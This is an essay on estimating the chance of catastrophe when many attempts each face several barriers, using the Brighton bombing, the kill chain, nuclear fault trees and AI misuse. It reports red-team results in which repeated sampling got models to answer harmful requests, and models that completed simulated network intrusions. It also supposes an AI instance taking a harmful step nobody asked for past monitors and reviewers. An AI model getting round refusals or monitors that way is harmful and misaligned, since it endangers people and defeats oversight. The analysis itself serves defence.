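# Probability of catastrophe when many attempts each face several barriers

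## Attempts, barriers and the chance that one gets through

Many disasters happen only if a person or machine tries to cause them and the attempt gets past several barriers. There may be a great many attempts. Each extra barrier makes any one attempt less likely to succeed, while each extra attempt makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. Working out how likely the disaster is means combining these two effects, which is an ordinary exercise in probability. The same calculation appears in computer security, reactor safety and counter-terrorism, and in arguments about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

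Security people have a saying for each effect. They say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a defender needs to break only one link of an attack. The sayings contradict each other if they are taken as claims about who has the advantage.

### Two sayings

A well-known version of the saying about attackers comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Early on 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb wrecked part of the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and most of her Cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. According to TheJournal.ie, the IRA claimed responsibility later that morning. Its statement included the line "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always". Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*,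 in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, gives the same words.

The line was a threat, but it also fits a campaign made of many attempts. *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984), the Financial Times's front-page report the day after the attack, ran beside a list of republican bombings in Britain since 1979. Several of those bombs killed people, one at the Attorney General's house injured nobody, and the authorities defused at least two. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber hid the Brighton bomb in room 629, on a long timer, 24 days before it went off. Nobody found it, and it exploded while the hotel was full of ministers. It failed only at the last step, when the blast damaged Thatcher's bathroom but missed her.

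The saying about defenders has a more technical source. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out how a skilled and patient intruder breaks into a computer network. The three worked at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. They divide an intrusion into seven phases:

1. The intruder researches targets (reconnaissance).
2. The intruder packs malicious code into something harmless-looking, such as a document (weaponization).
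3. The package goes to the victim, often by email (delivery).
4. The code runs on the victim's machine (exploitation).
5. It installs a back door (installation).
6. The back door opens a channel through which the intruder controls the machine (command and control).
7. The intruder does what they came for, usually copying out data (actions on objectives).

Hutchins and colleagues took the term "kill chain" from military targeting, where a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. They write that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary".

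Their case study is three malicious emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had documented but not yet patched. The second came a day later from the same sender address, with the same malicious code. The third came on 23 March and exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, so no patch could have stopped it at the exploitation phase. But the intruder had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, and it carried the same back door. The defenders recognised the overlap and blocked the email at delivery.

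The kill chain describes a single attempt, which fails if any barrier holds, while the IRA's line describes a series of attempts, of which only one has to succeed. Which side has the advantage depends on how hard it is to pass every barrier relative to the number of attempts, and neither saying includes that comparison.

Hutchins and colleagues go further and claim that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. The chain alone does not support this claim, so their argument depends on repetition. Intruders reuse tools because new ones cost money, and defenders learn from each failed attempt, so later attempts meet better defences, provided that the defenders adapt faster than the intruder does. This is plausible when a company faces one persistent adversary, but much less so when a thousand unconnected people each try once, in different ways.

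### Passing a barrier

An *attempt* is one try, by a person or a machine, that would cause the catastrophe if it got past everything in its way. A *barrier* is anything it has to get past. A barrier can be a safeguard, such as an email filter, or a difficulty of the task itself, such as the 2009 intruder's need for an unknown flaw in PowerPoint. The calculation treats both kinds alike.

The *pass probability* of a barrier, written p, is the chance that an attempt gets past it, given that the attempt has reached it. This is a *conditional probability*, meaning one calculated only among the cases where some condition holds. An attempt reaches a later barrier only if it was good or lucky enough to pass the earlier ones. Hutchins and colleagues use the same idea when they observe that analysts who detect an intrusion at one phase can assume that the earlier phases succeeded.

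Suppose that 100 people try to rob a vault protected by a guard and then a lock. Twenty get past the guard, and five of those twenty open the lock. The probability of getting past the guard is 20 in 100, or 0.2, and the probability of opening the lock, for those who got past the guard, is 5 in 20, or 0.25. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which matches the five robbers in 100 who succeeded.

Multiplying goes wrong if the second number comes from somewhere else. Say the manufacturer had earlier tried the lock on all 100 people, with no guard present, and ten had opened it. The full picture would be this:

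| | Can open the lock | Cannot open the lock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the guard | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Does not get past the guard | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Multiplying the guard's 0.2 by the manufacturer's 0.1 gives an expected two successful robberies, but there were five. The robbers who got past the guard were better than average with locks, perhaps because they prepared more carefully.

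Two events are *independent* when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Getting past the guard and being able to open the lock are not independent here, because those who get past the guard have a 25% chance of being able to open the lock, compared with 10% for robbers overall. If the two were independent, two of the twenty who got past the guard and eight of the eighty who didn't would be able to open the lock, which is 10% of each group, and the manufacturer's figure would be right for those who got past the guard. Attempts can also depend on each other, for instance when the first robber tells the second how the lock works.

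### "And" and "or"

A robber must get past both the guard and the lock to succeed, but the vault is robbed if any robber succeeds. Adding barriers therefore lowers the chance of a robbery, and adding robbers raises it. If two independent robbers each have a 5% chance, the chance that both fail is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.75%. Adding 5% and 5% gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the rare case in which both succeed.

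For the defender, "and" and "or" swap places. An attempt fails if the guard *or* the lock holds, and the vault is safe only if the first robber fails *and* the second fails *and* so on. The same reversal applies across different dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that dividing a budget among several threats to humanity's survival is unlike many other choices. Humanity has to survive every one of the threats, so strong protection against one does not make up for certain failure against another.

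Engineers who analyse accidents draw this logic as a fault tree, a diagram in which "and" and "or" gates connect the unwanted event at the top to the individual failures below that could produce it. A *cut set* is any set of failures that is enough to cause the top event. A *minimal cut set* is one that stops being enough if any failure is removed from it.

Suppose that the vault also has a ventilation shaft with a grille over it. The minimal cut sets are then the pair "guard fails, lock fails" and the single failure "grille fails". The pair "guard fails, grille fails" is also sufficient, but it is not minimal, because the grille's failure is enough on its own. Each minimal cut set defines one *route*, a set of barriers whose failure is enough for an attempt to succeed. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting through the front door and a one-in-three chance of getting through the grille, the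 overall chance of getting in is at least one in three.

### The reference case

If 1,000,000 independent attempts each face six independent barriers, and each barrier has a pass probability of 0.1, then on average 100,000 attempts get past the first barrier, 10,000 past the second, 1,000 past the third, 100 past the fourth, 10 past the fifth and one past the sixth. Here the number of attempts N is 1,000,000, the number of barriers k is 6, and the per-attempt success probability q is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The expected number of successes, λ (lambda), is N times q, which is 1.

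Even when a million attempts produce one success on average, the chance of at least one success is only about 63%. If the same million attempts were repeated many times, some repetitions would have two or three successes and about 37% would have none. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger. They are easy to multiply, and they give an answer far enough from 0% and 100% that a change in any input has a visible effect.

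The number of attempts that a barrier has blocked mostly reflects where it stands in the sequence. In this case, all six barriers are equally strong, yet the first stops 900,000 attempts and the sixth stops about nine. A seventh barrier behind them would face one attempt on average, so its owner would have almost no record from which to judge it.

### What counts as one attempt

For a burglary or a bombing the unit is fairly obvious. For AI there is a choice, and at least four units are reasonable:

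- **A misuse by one person.** Somebody asks a chatbot for help with making a weapon. The barriers include the model's refusal, the company's monitoring of accounts, and the difficulty of the laboratory work.
- **An action by one AI instance**, that is, one running copy of a model, which takes a harmful step that nobody asked for. The barriers might be limits on its permissions, an automated monitor and a human reviewer.
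- **One deployment**, meaning the release of one model for use.
- **One year of operation** of a system.

A person who asks a chatbot a dangerous question out of curiosity does not count as making an attempt, because no catastrophe would follow even if the chatbot answered in full. The number of attempts may therefore be far smaller than the number of alarming messages.

The probability and the count can use any unit, as long as both use the same one. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success and there are 1,000 tries a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is about one in a thousand. A thousand such years include the same million tries as the reference case, so the chance is the same 63%. Mixing units causes errors. If 100,000 people try ten times each, an analyst who counts people but uses the probability for a single try gets about 9.5% instead of the correct 63%.

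Larger units also make the barriers harder to model separately. An attempt either passes a barrier or fails to, but a year of operation does not pass one in any clear sense. Anyone who counts in years therefore has to estimate the chance of catastrophe for a whole year directly or calculate it from smaller units.

### How people judge chains and repeated tries

People who skip the arithmetic tend to get both halves of the problem wrong, in opposite directions. The evidence goes back to Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, who asked subjects to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the gambles, which involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw:

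| Bet | How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Simple | Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Many tries | Draw red at least once in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The chain bet wins with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, which is 0.478. The bet on many tries loses with that same probability, so it wins with probability 0.522. A significant majority of the subjects preferred the chain bet to the simple one, and subjects also preferred the simple bet to the one with many tries. In both comparisons, most people bet on the less likely event.

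Tversky and Kahneman explain this by *anchoring*. People start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and do not adjust it enough for the seven draws, so they overestimate the chance that all seven succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one does. Tversky and Kahneman expect the same error outside the laboratory. Planners are too optimistic about a new product because every step of the plan has to work. People underestimate the risk that a nuclear reactor will malfunction because the failure of any one essential component is enough to cause it.

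A catastrophe that needs many steps and allows many attempts has both structures. People who start from a one-in-ten chance at each barrier will tend to put the chance of passing all six well above one in a million. If they start from one in a million per attempt, they will tend to find 63% implausibly high as the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds. The first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The experiment doesn't measure the size of either error. The bets were only two percentage points apart, so the choices show how people ranked them but not how far off their probabilities were. The experiment also involved seven draws, far fewer than a million attempts.

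Findings of this type face a more general objection. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, analysed 604 experiments, including studies of how people judge compound events. Research in the 1960s had found people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians. Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute the gloomier view that replaced it partly to a change of method. Earlier experimenters had often let subjects learn from experience, whereas later ones mostly described a problem in words. This is a good reason to doubt that people are hopeless at probability in general, but it is less reassuring about catastrophes. The operator of an email filter sees thousands of attempts and can learn how often one gets through. Nobody gets that practice with attempts at catastrophe, so whoever judges the risk has to work from a description.

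## The calculation when attempts are independent and barriers are equal

The calculation takes only a few lines if every attempt has the same probability of passing each barrier and no attempt affects another. Few real dangers are that simple, but this case is useful because it shows how many more attempts would offset an added barrier, and because engineers have applied the same formulas to nuclear reactors for decades.

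### From one barrier to at least one success

Each barrier multiplies an attempt's chance of success by p, so with k equal barriers the per-attempt success probability is

q = p^k

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply stage probabilities in the same way to model AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks.

The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, P, follows in the same way as for the two robbers. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N, and P is whatever remains:

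P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

In the reference case, a single attempt fails with probability 0.999999. All one million attempts fail with probability 0.999999 to the power 1,000,000, which is 0.3679. P is therefore 0.6321, or about 63%.

### A shorter formula, and when it fails

The number e, about 2.718, gives a shortcut. When q is small, e^(−q) is almost equal to 1 − q. The difference is about q²/2, which in the reference case is half a trillionth. Putting e^(−q) in place of 1 − q turns (1 − q)^N into e^(−Nq), and Nq is the expected number of successes, λ. So

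P ≈ 1 − e^(−λ), where λ = Nq = N × p^k

With λ = 1 this gives 0.6321 again, and the two formulas first disagree in the seventh decimal place. In the approximation, N, p and k affect the answer only through λ, so a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each are about as dangerous as a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each.

The approximation fails when q is large. In every row below λ is 1, so the shortcut always gives 63.2%:

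| Attempts (N) | Success probability per attempt (q) | Exact chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 63.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 63.2% |

The shortcut always underestimates the probability of catastrophe, because e^(−q) is slightly larger than 1 − q. At q = 0.1 the error never exceeds about two percentage points, whatever the number of attempts. For larger q there is no reason to use the shortcut, since the exact formula is easy to work out. Neither formula holds if the attempts are not independent.

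The same approximation gives the chance of exactly one success, exactly two, and so on. These probabilities form the Poisson distribution. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, tested the approximation on a factory whose products each have a one-in-ten chance of being defective. In a batch of 10, the exact chance of finding one defective item is 0.3874 and the approximation gives 0.3679. In a batch of 20, the figures are 0.2702 and 0.2707. Because the approximation is this close with only 20 items and a fairly high defect rate, it is safe for almost any case that involves thousands of attempts.

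People often go further and treat λ itself as the probability, which is accurate only when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 this gives 10% when the correct answer is 9.5%, and at λ = 1 it gives 100% when the correct answer is 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with the same numbers as the reference case. They consider a language model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They are right that the model would produce at least one harmful answer a day on average, but they also write the chance of at least one as approximately equal to 1. If the chance per query were exactly one in a million, about 37% of days would pass without a harmful answer. The error matters little to their argument, because the queries continue every day and the chance of a harmful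 answer within a week is 99.9%. It would matter more if the danger lasted only one day.

### Three ranges

The effect of changing λ on P depends on how large λ is. The table shows the chance of at least one success before and after a defender halves λ, for example by preventing half of the attempts.

| λ | P | P after halving λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 39.3% |
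| 3 | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 30 | over 99.9999999% | 99.99997% |

**When λ is well below 1**, P is about equal to λ, so halving either the number of attempts or the per-attempt success probability roughly halves the risk, as intuition suggests. It can be hard to keep λ this low, though, because it adds up over time. A danger with λ = 0.1 in each year has a 9.5% chance of happening in any one year, a 63% chance within ten years and a 95% chance within thirty. If λ instead starts at 0.1 and halves every year, the total over all future years is only 0.2, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 18%.

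**When λ is near 1**, the outcome is hardest to predict. The chance is even at λ ≈ 0.69. Around λ = 1, a 10% change in λ moves P by three to four percentage points, more than it would anywhere else, so small errors in the inputs have their largest effect here. Large errors make the estimate almost useless. An analyst who estimates λ at 1 but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction can say only that P lies between 9.5% and 99.995%.

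**When λ is above 3**, P exceeds 95% and modest improvements do little. A 10% cut in λ lowers P from 95.0% to 93.3% if λ starts at 3, and by less than a hundredth of a percentage point if it starts at 10. Even halving λ from 10 to 5 leaves P above 99%, though it delays the first success. If attempts come at a steady rate and λ is 10 a year, the first success comes after about five weeks on average, and halving λ makes that about ten weeks. The delay is useful if the defenders build another barrier in that time, but otherwise it only postpones the first success.

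An unchanged system can pass through all three ranges as its user base grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Suppose it does so once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 requests has λ = 0.001 and would miss the problem 999 times in 1,000. At a billion requests, λ is 1,000 and at least one dangerous answer is practically certain. Jones and colleagues propose a way to extrapolate from a test of manageable size. They used it to predict several kinds of bad behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

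### Changing one input of the reference case

A tenfold change in attempts, or one barrier more or fewer, moves the reference case as follows:

| Case | N | k | λ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1 | 63% |
| A tenth as many attempts | 100,000 | 6 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Ten times as many attempts | 10,000,000 | 6 | 10 | 99.995% |
| A seventh barrier | 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
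| One barrier fewer | 1,000,000 | 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Ten times as many attempts and a seventh barrier | 10,000,000 | 7 | 1 | 63% |

Adding a seventh barrier reduces the risk as much as persuading 900,000 of the million not to try. Which is easier depends on the danger. A company can add a check to its own product more easily than it can change strangers' intentions, whereas a police force may find it easier to catch plotters early than to secure every hotel. The table leaves out changes to p, which can have a large effect because they act on all six barriers at once.

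### How many attempts a set of barriers can withstand

Setting P to one half in the shorter formula gives e^(−λ) = 0.5. The value of λ that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of 2 (the power to which e must be raised to give 2), which is 0.69. Since λ = Nq, the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one success is

N = 0.69 / q

In the reference case, a 50% chance of catastrophe takes about 693,000 attempts. Changing the numerator gives the number for any other chance. It takes about 10,000 attempts to reach 1%, 3 million to reach 95% and 4.6 million to reach 99%. Going from 1% to 99% therefore takes about 460 times as many attempts. Adding three one-in-ten barriers would more than offset that increase, because it cuts λ by a factor of 1,000.

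Repeated sampling from a language model is a rare case in which attempts are independent, because the model generates each answer separately from the same prompt and settings. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, and collected 10,000 answers to each request. By the formula, if each answer has a 0.007% chance of being harmful, a request has a 50% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer per request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

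The formula also gives a reason for caution about those figures. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and it had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that received only harmless answers. A harmful answer is also not a catastrophe in itself, because it means only that one barrier, the model's refusal, failed for one request.

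### How many barriers a number of attempts requires

The trade also runs the other way. Suppose that a defender expects N attempts and wants to hold λ at 1. That requires N × p^k = 1. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the number of barriers:

k = ln N / ln(1/p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a million attempts and p = 0.1, k is 13.8 / 2.3, which is 6, as in the reference case. If attempts increase tenfold, k has to rise by ln 10 / ln(1/p). The size of that rise depends heavily on how strong each barrier is:

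| Pass probability (p) | Attempts for an even chance against six barriers | Barriers needed to hold λ at 1 against a million attempts | Extra barriers for each tenfold rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 693 billion | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 693,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 131 | 21.9 |

The fractions come from treating k as continuous. A real defender has to round up, for example from 19.9 barriers to 20.

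The number of attempts that a set of barriers can withstand depends heavily on the strength of each barrier. Six barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten typically hold for hundreds of thousands of attempts, while six that each stop half typically hold for a few dozen. Six that each stop one attempt in ten have less than an even chance of stopping a single attempt. If the number of attempts doubles every year, a defender has to add a barrier about every three years and four months to keep λ constant when p = 0.1, one a year when p = 0.5, and between six and seven a year when p = 0.9. The new barriers also have to be as strong as the old ones and independent of them, and such barriers get harder to find as the obvious ideas run out.

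A λ of 1 is also a poor target because it leaves a 63% chance of disaster. Reducing P to 1% requires a λ of 0.01. With a million attempts, that takes two more barriers at p = 0.1, seven more at p = 0.5 and 44 more at p = 0.9.

Counting barriers can therefore mislead badly. Anterola and colleagues tested AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Four models that they list, released between August 2024 and February 2026, never completed it. Of two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 tries and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If the steps were equally hard, these rates would correspond to pass probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.98 per step. At a success rate of 6 in 10, two independent tries have an 84% chance of producing at least one complete intrusion, despite the 32 steps. Ten tries give only a rough idea of the success rate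 (Anterola and colleagues put the range for 2 in 10 at roughly 3% to 56%), and they warn that the test does not measure success against real companies.

Their model of ransomware illustrates a similar point. For an attack on a small or medium-sized company by a group in the middle of their five tiers of attacker, the stage probabilities multiply to 0.084. If that were right, eight independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anterola and colleagues call the number a placeholder, and varying just two of the stages moves it between about 0.05 and 0.12, but the number of attempts needed for an even chance still only ranges from 14 to 6. Criminals try far more often than that, so some ordinary ransomware attacks will certainly succeed, and the question is how many do in a year.

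### The same formulas in reactor safety

Reliability engineers came to this calculation by studying equipment failure. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (NUREG-0492) grew out of a course that had trained more than 200 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff and contractors since 1975. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described the earlier handbook as the leading technical source on how to carry out a fault-tree analysis.

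A reactor's safety system fails if all the components in any one minimal cut set are out of action at the same time. Vesely and colleagues assume that components fail independently, so they multiply the components' probabilities of being out of action to get the probability of each cut set. In their example, one component is unavailable 1% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, so both are down together 0.001% of the time. This is the formula for q, with failed components in place of passed barriers. They then calculate the probability that the whole system fails, which is the chance that at least one cut set occurs. If the cut sets have no components in common, this is 1 minus the product of their chances of not occurring. When all n cut sets have the same probability p, it becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the formula for P.

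As a quick estimate, Vesely and colleagues add the cut sets' probabilities together, which they call the *rare-event approximation*. This is the same step as treating λ as the probability, and it errs on the high side, which suits a safety engineer. The approximation is accurate only when the total is small. If the total is below 0.1, the error is about 5% at most. In the reference case each attempt has a probability of only one in a million, but adding them up gives 100% where the answer is 63%. In one passage, Vesely and colleagues say that the approximation is accurate to within about 10% when each event has a probability below 0.1, which is not true in general. Later in the book they state the condition for the system's total probability.

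Cut sets usually share components. When analysts apply 1 minus the product anyway, they call the result the *minimal cut set upper bound*, or min-cut upper bound. According to the *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), analysts use cut sets to estimate the system's failure probability when they cannot calculate it exactly, and this bound can count some failures twice. The overestimate is very small when failure probabilities are below 0.001, but it can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

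A small example shows where the excess comes from. A system fails if A and B both fail, or if A and C both fail, and each of the three fails independently half of the time. A must fail along with at least one of B and C, so the exact probability is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The two cut sets each have a probability of 25%, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.75², or 43.8%, and their sum is 50%. If each component instead fails one time in a thousand, the exact answer, the bound and the sum agree to within 0.05%.

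The handbook also gives a formula for repeated attempts. If a pump or valve has a probability p of failing each time an operator calls on it, the probability that it fails at least once in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Vesely and colleagues approximate this as np when np is below 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes if each call is treated as an attempt and each failure as a catastrophe.

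### The expected number and the chance of at least one

If the attempts in the reference case carry on regardless of what happens, the possible outcomes are:

| Number of successes | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| One | 36.8% |
| Two | 18.4% |
| Three | 6.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% |

The average number of successes, λ, is 1. The first success contributes 0.63 of this, and any later ones contribute 0.37. If each success is a stolen credit card, the losses add up, so λ is the right measure. But if the first success ends civilisation, later ones add no harm, and the right measure is P, the probability of at least one success.

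Vesely and colleagues make the same distinction between repairable and non-repairable components. A non-repairable component can fail only once, so its expected number of failures equals its probability of failure. A repairable component can fail repeatedly, and its expected number of failures can be much larger than 1. For repairable components, they use the expected number to approximate the probability only when the expected number is below 0.1. An irreversible catastrophe is like the failure of a non-repairable component. The expected number of catastrophes that actually happen is P, while λ is the expected number if the world could reset after each one.

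The difference changes which precautions look best. Suppose that one danger has λ = 20 and another has λ = 0.2, and that a defender can halve only one of them. Halving the larger prevents ten successes on average, compared with 0.1 for the smaller, so it is clearly the better choice for credit-card theft. If a single success is irreversible, however, halving the larger lowers its P by less than 0.005 percentage points, from near-certainty to 99.995%, whereas halving the smaller lowers its P from 18% to 9.5%.

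Anterola and colleagues measure risk as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the success probability times the harm per success. This suits their cyber model. About 73% of the $67.9 billion a year that they attribute to public access to an advanced AI model comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where successes are numerous and each does little harm. They describe the inputs as illustrative, so the total is an example of the method more than a forecast. They write the same formula for biological attacks but do not estimate the number of attempts. An engineered epidemic could happen more than once, so the expected number still has some meaning there. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, expected harm is a fair guide while λ is well below 1, because P and λ are then nearly equal, but at λ = 10 it would count the same loss about ten times.

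## Which input moves the result most

In the formula λ = N × p^k, the number of attempts N appears once, while the pass probability p appears k times, once for each barrier. Raising p by some percentage therefore raises λ much more than raising N by the same percentage. Which input a defender should worry about also depends on how fast each one changes and how hard it is to estimate.

### Changing each input by the same percentage

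If N rises by 1%, λ rises by 1%. If p rises by 1% at each of six barriers, λ rises by a factor of 1.01⁶, or about 6.2%. For small changes, a 1% rise in p raises λ by about k%. Logarithms show why, because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln λ = ln N + k ln p

A small change in the logarithm of a number is almost equal to the number's percentage change, so percentage changes in N count once and percentage changes in p count k times. In the reference case, the effects on the chance of at least one success are:

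| Change | λ | P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% |
| 10% more attempts | 1.1 | 67% |
| 10% higher p at every barrier | 1.77 | 83% |
| Twice as many attempts | 2 | 86% |
| Twice the p at every barrier | 64 | practically 100% |
| Half as many attempts | 0.5 | 39% |
| Half the p at every barrier | 0.016 | 1.6% |

This comparison assumes that p changes at all six barriers. If only one barrier becomes 10% easier to pass, λ rises by 10%, the same as for 10% more attempts. The most important inputs are therefore those that affect many barriers at once, such as a more capable AI model that helps an attacker with every step. If such a model raises p from 0.1 to 0.11 at every barrier and the defender can strengthen only one in response, that barrier's pass probability must fall from 0.11 to about 0.062 to bring λ back to 1.

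An extra barrier helps much less if it is weak. A seventh barrier with a pass probability of 0.9 cuts λ by only 10%. Halving the pass probability of each of the six existing barriers cuts λ by a factor of 64, as much as adding six new barriers that each stop half of the attempts.

Longer chains are more sensitive to p. In the 32-step simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues describe, one model had a 2 in 10 chance of finishing and another had a 6 in 10 chance. A pass probability about 3.5% higher at each step was enough to produce that gap, and a tester who looked at single steps would barely notice such a small difference.

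Because p cannot exceed 1, a barrier's pass probability can rise tenfold from 0.1 but only about 5% from 0.95. Once every p is close to 1, almost every attempt succeeds, and λ can grow much further only through N.

### How errors in the inputs combine

If the estimate of N is off by up to a factor of 2, so is λ, and the true P in the reference case lies between 39% and 86%. If all six pass probabilities are off by up to a factor of 2 in the same direction, λ can be off by a factor of 64, and P could be anything from 1.6% to near certainty. N would have to be off by a factor of 64 to have the same effect.

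Errors in the same direction are likely when the six estimates share a source. An analyst may underrate attackers in general, or may rely on tests of an AI model that newer models have overtaken. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. Suppose that each of the six is equally likely to be twice the true value or half of it:

| How the six errors fall | Error in λ | Probability |
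|---|---|---|
| Three each way | None | 31% |
| Four one way, two the other | Factor of 4 | 47% |
| Five one way, one the other | Factor of 16 | 19% |
| All six the same way | Factor of 64 | 3% |

When errors are independent, the typical error in ln λ grows with the square root of their number. Six errors of a factor of 2 therefore give a typical error of √6 × ln 2, or 1.70, in ln λ, which is a factor of about 5.5 in λ. This is much smaller than a factor of 64, but if λ was estimated at 1, it still leaves a range of 17% to 99.6% for P.

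Uncertainty also changes the best single figure for P. In the reference case, averaging P over all the outcomes in the table gives 59%, slightly below the 63% that comes from treating the estimates as exact. With 10,000 attempts instead of a million, λ is 0.01 and the average is 3.4%, compared with 1.0% when the estimates are treated as exact. The average is higher because P rises from 1% to 47% if the true λ is 64 times the estimate, but only falls from 1% to almost zero if it is 64 times smaller. An analyst who calculates a small risk from uncertain pass probabilities should therefore report a larger one.

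### Growth over time

Growth rates follow the same rule as small changes:

growth of λ = growth of N + k × growth of p

The rule is exact for continuously compounded rates. For yearly percentages, multiplying the growth factors is safer. With six barriers, a 12% yearly rise in p multiplies λ by 1.12⁶, or 1.97, each year, almost the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

Suppose that a danger begins with 10,000 attempts a year against the six barriers of the reference case, so that λ is 0.01 a year. The chance of at least one success within a given year then develops as follows:

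| | First year | Two years later | Four years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts double every year | 1.0% | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |
| p rises 12% every year | 1.0% | 3.8% | 14% | 45% |
| Both | 1.0% | 14% | 91% | practically 100% |

After six years of 12% growth, p has only doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20. In the row where attempts double each year, there are 64 times as many attempts after the same six years. The two changes are about equally dangerous, but an observer would be much more likely to notice the growth in attempts.

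If the number of attempts doubles every year, defenders must cut the pass probability at each of the six barriers by about 11% a year to keep λ constant.

### Success rates in tests of AI models

Nobody can measure how often attempts pass the barriers to a catastrophe, but governments and companies do measure how often AI models complete hacking tasks. Those rates have risen far faster than 12% a year. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, at least a 5.5-fold increase. If an attack had six barriers and each resembled one of these tasks, λ would have grown almost 30,000-fold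 with no change in the number of attempts.

OpenAI's own figures rose even faster. They measure success on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gives success rates of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The ratio of the second rate to the first, raised to the sixth power, is about 500.

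These multiplications overstate the danger in at least one respect, because the barriers to a real attack do not all get easier together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on short single-skill challenges rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. If an attack needed one success of each kind and the rates could simply be multiplied, the chance of completing it would rise from 41% to 52%. It could not rise further without better evasion, because the other two rates are already 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

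### The Zero Energy test

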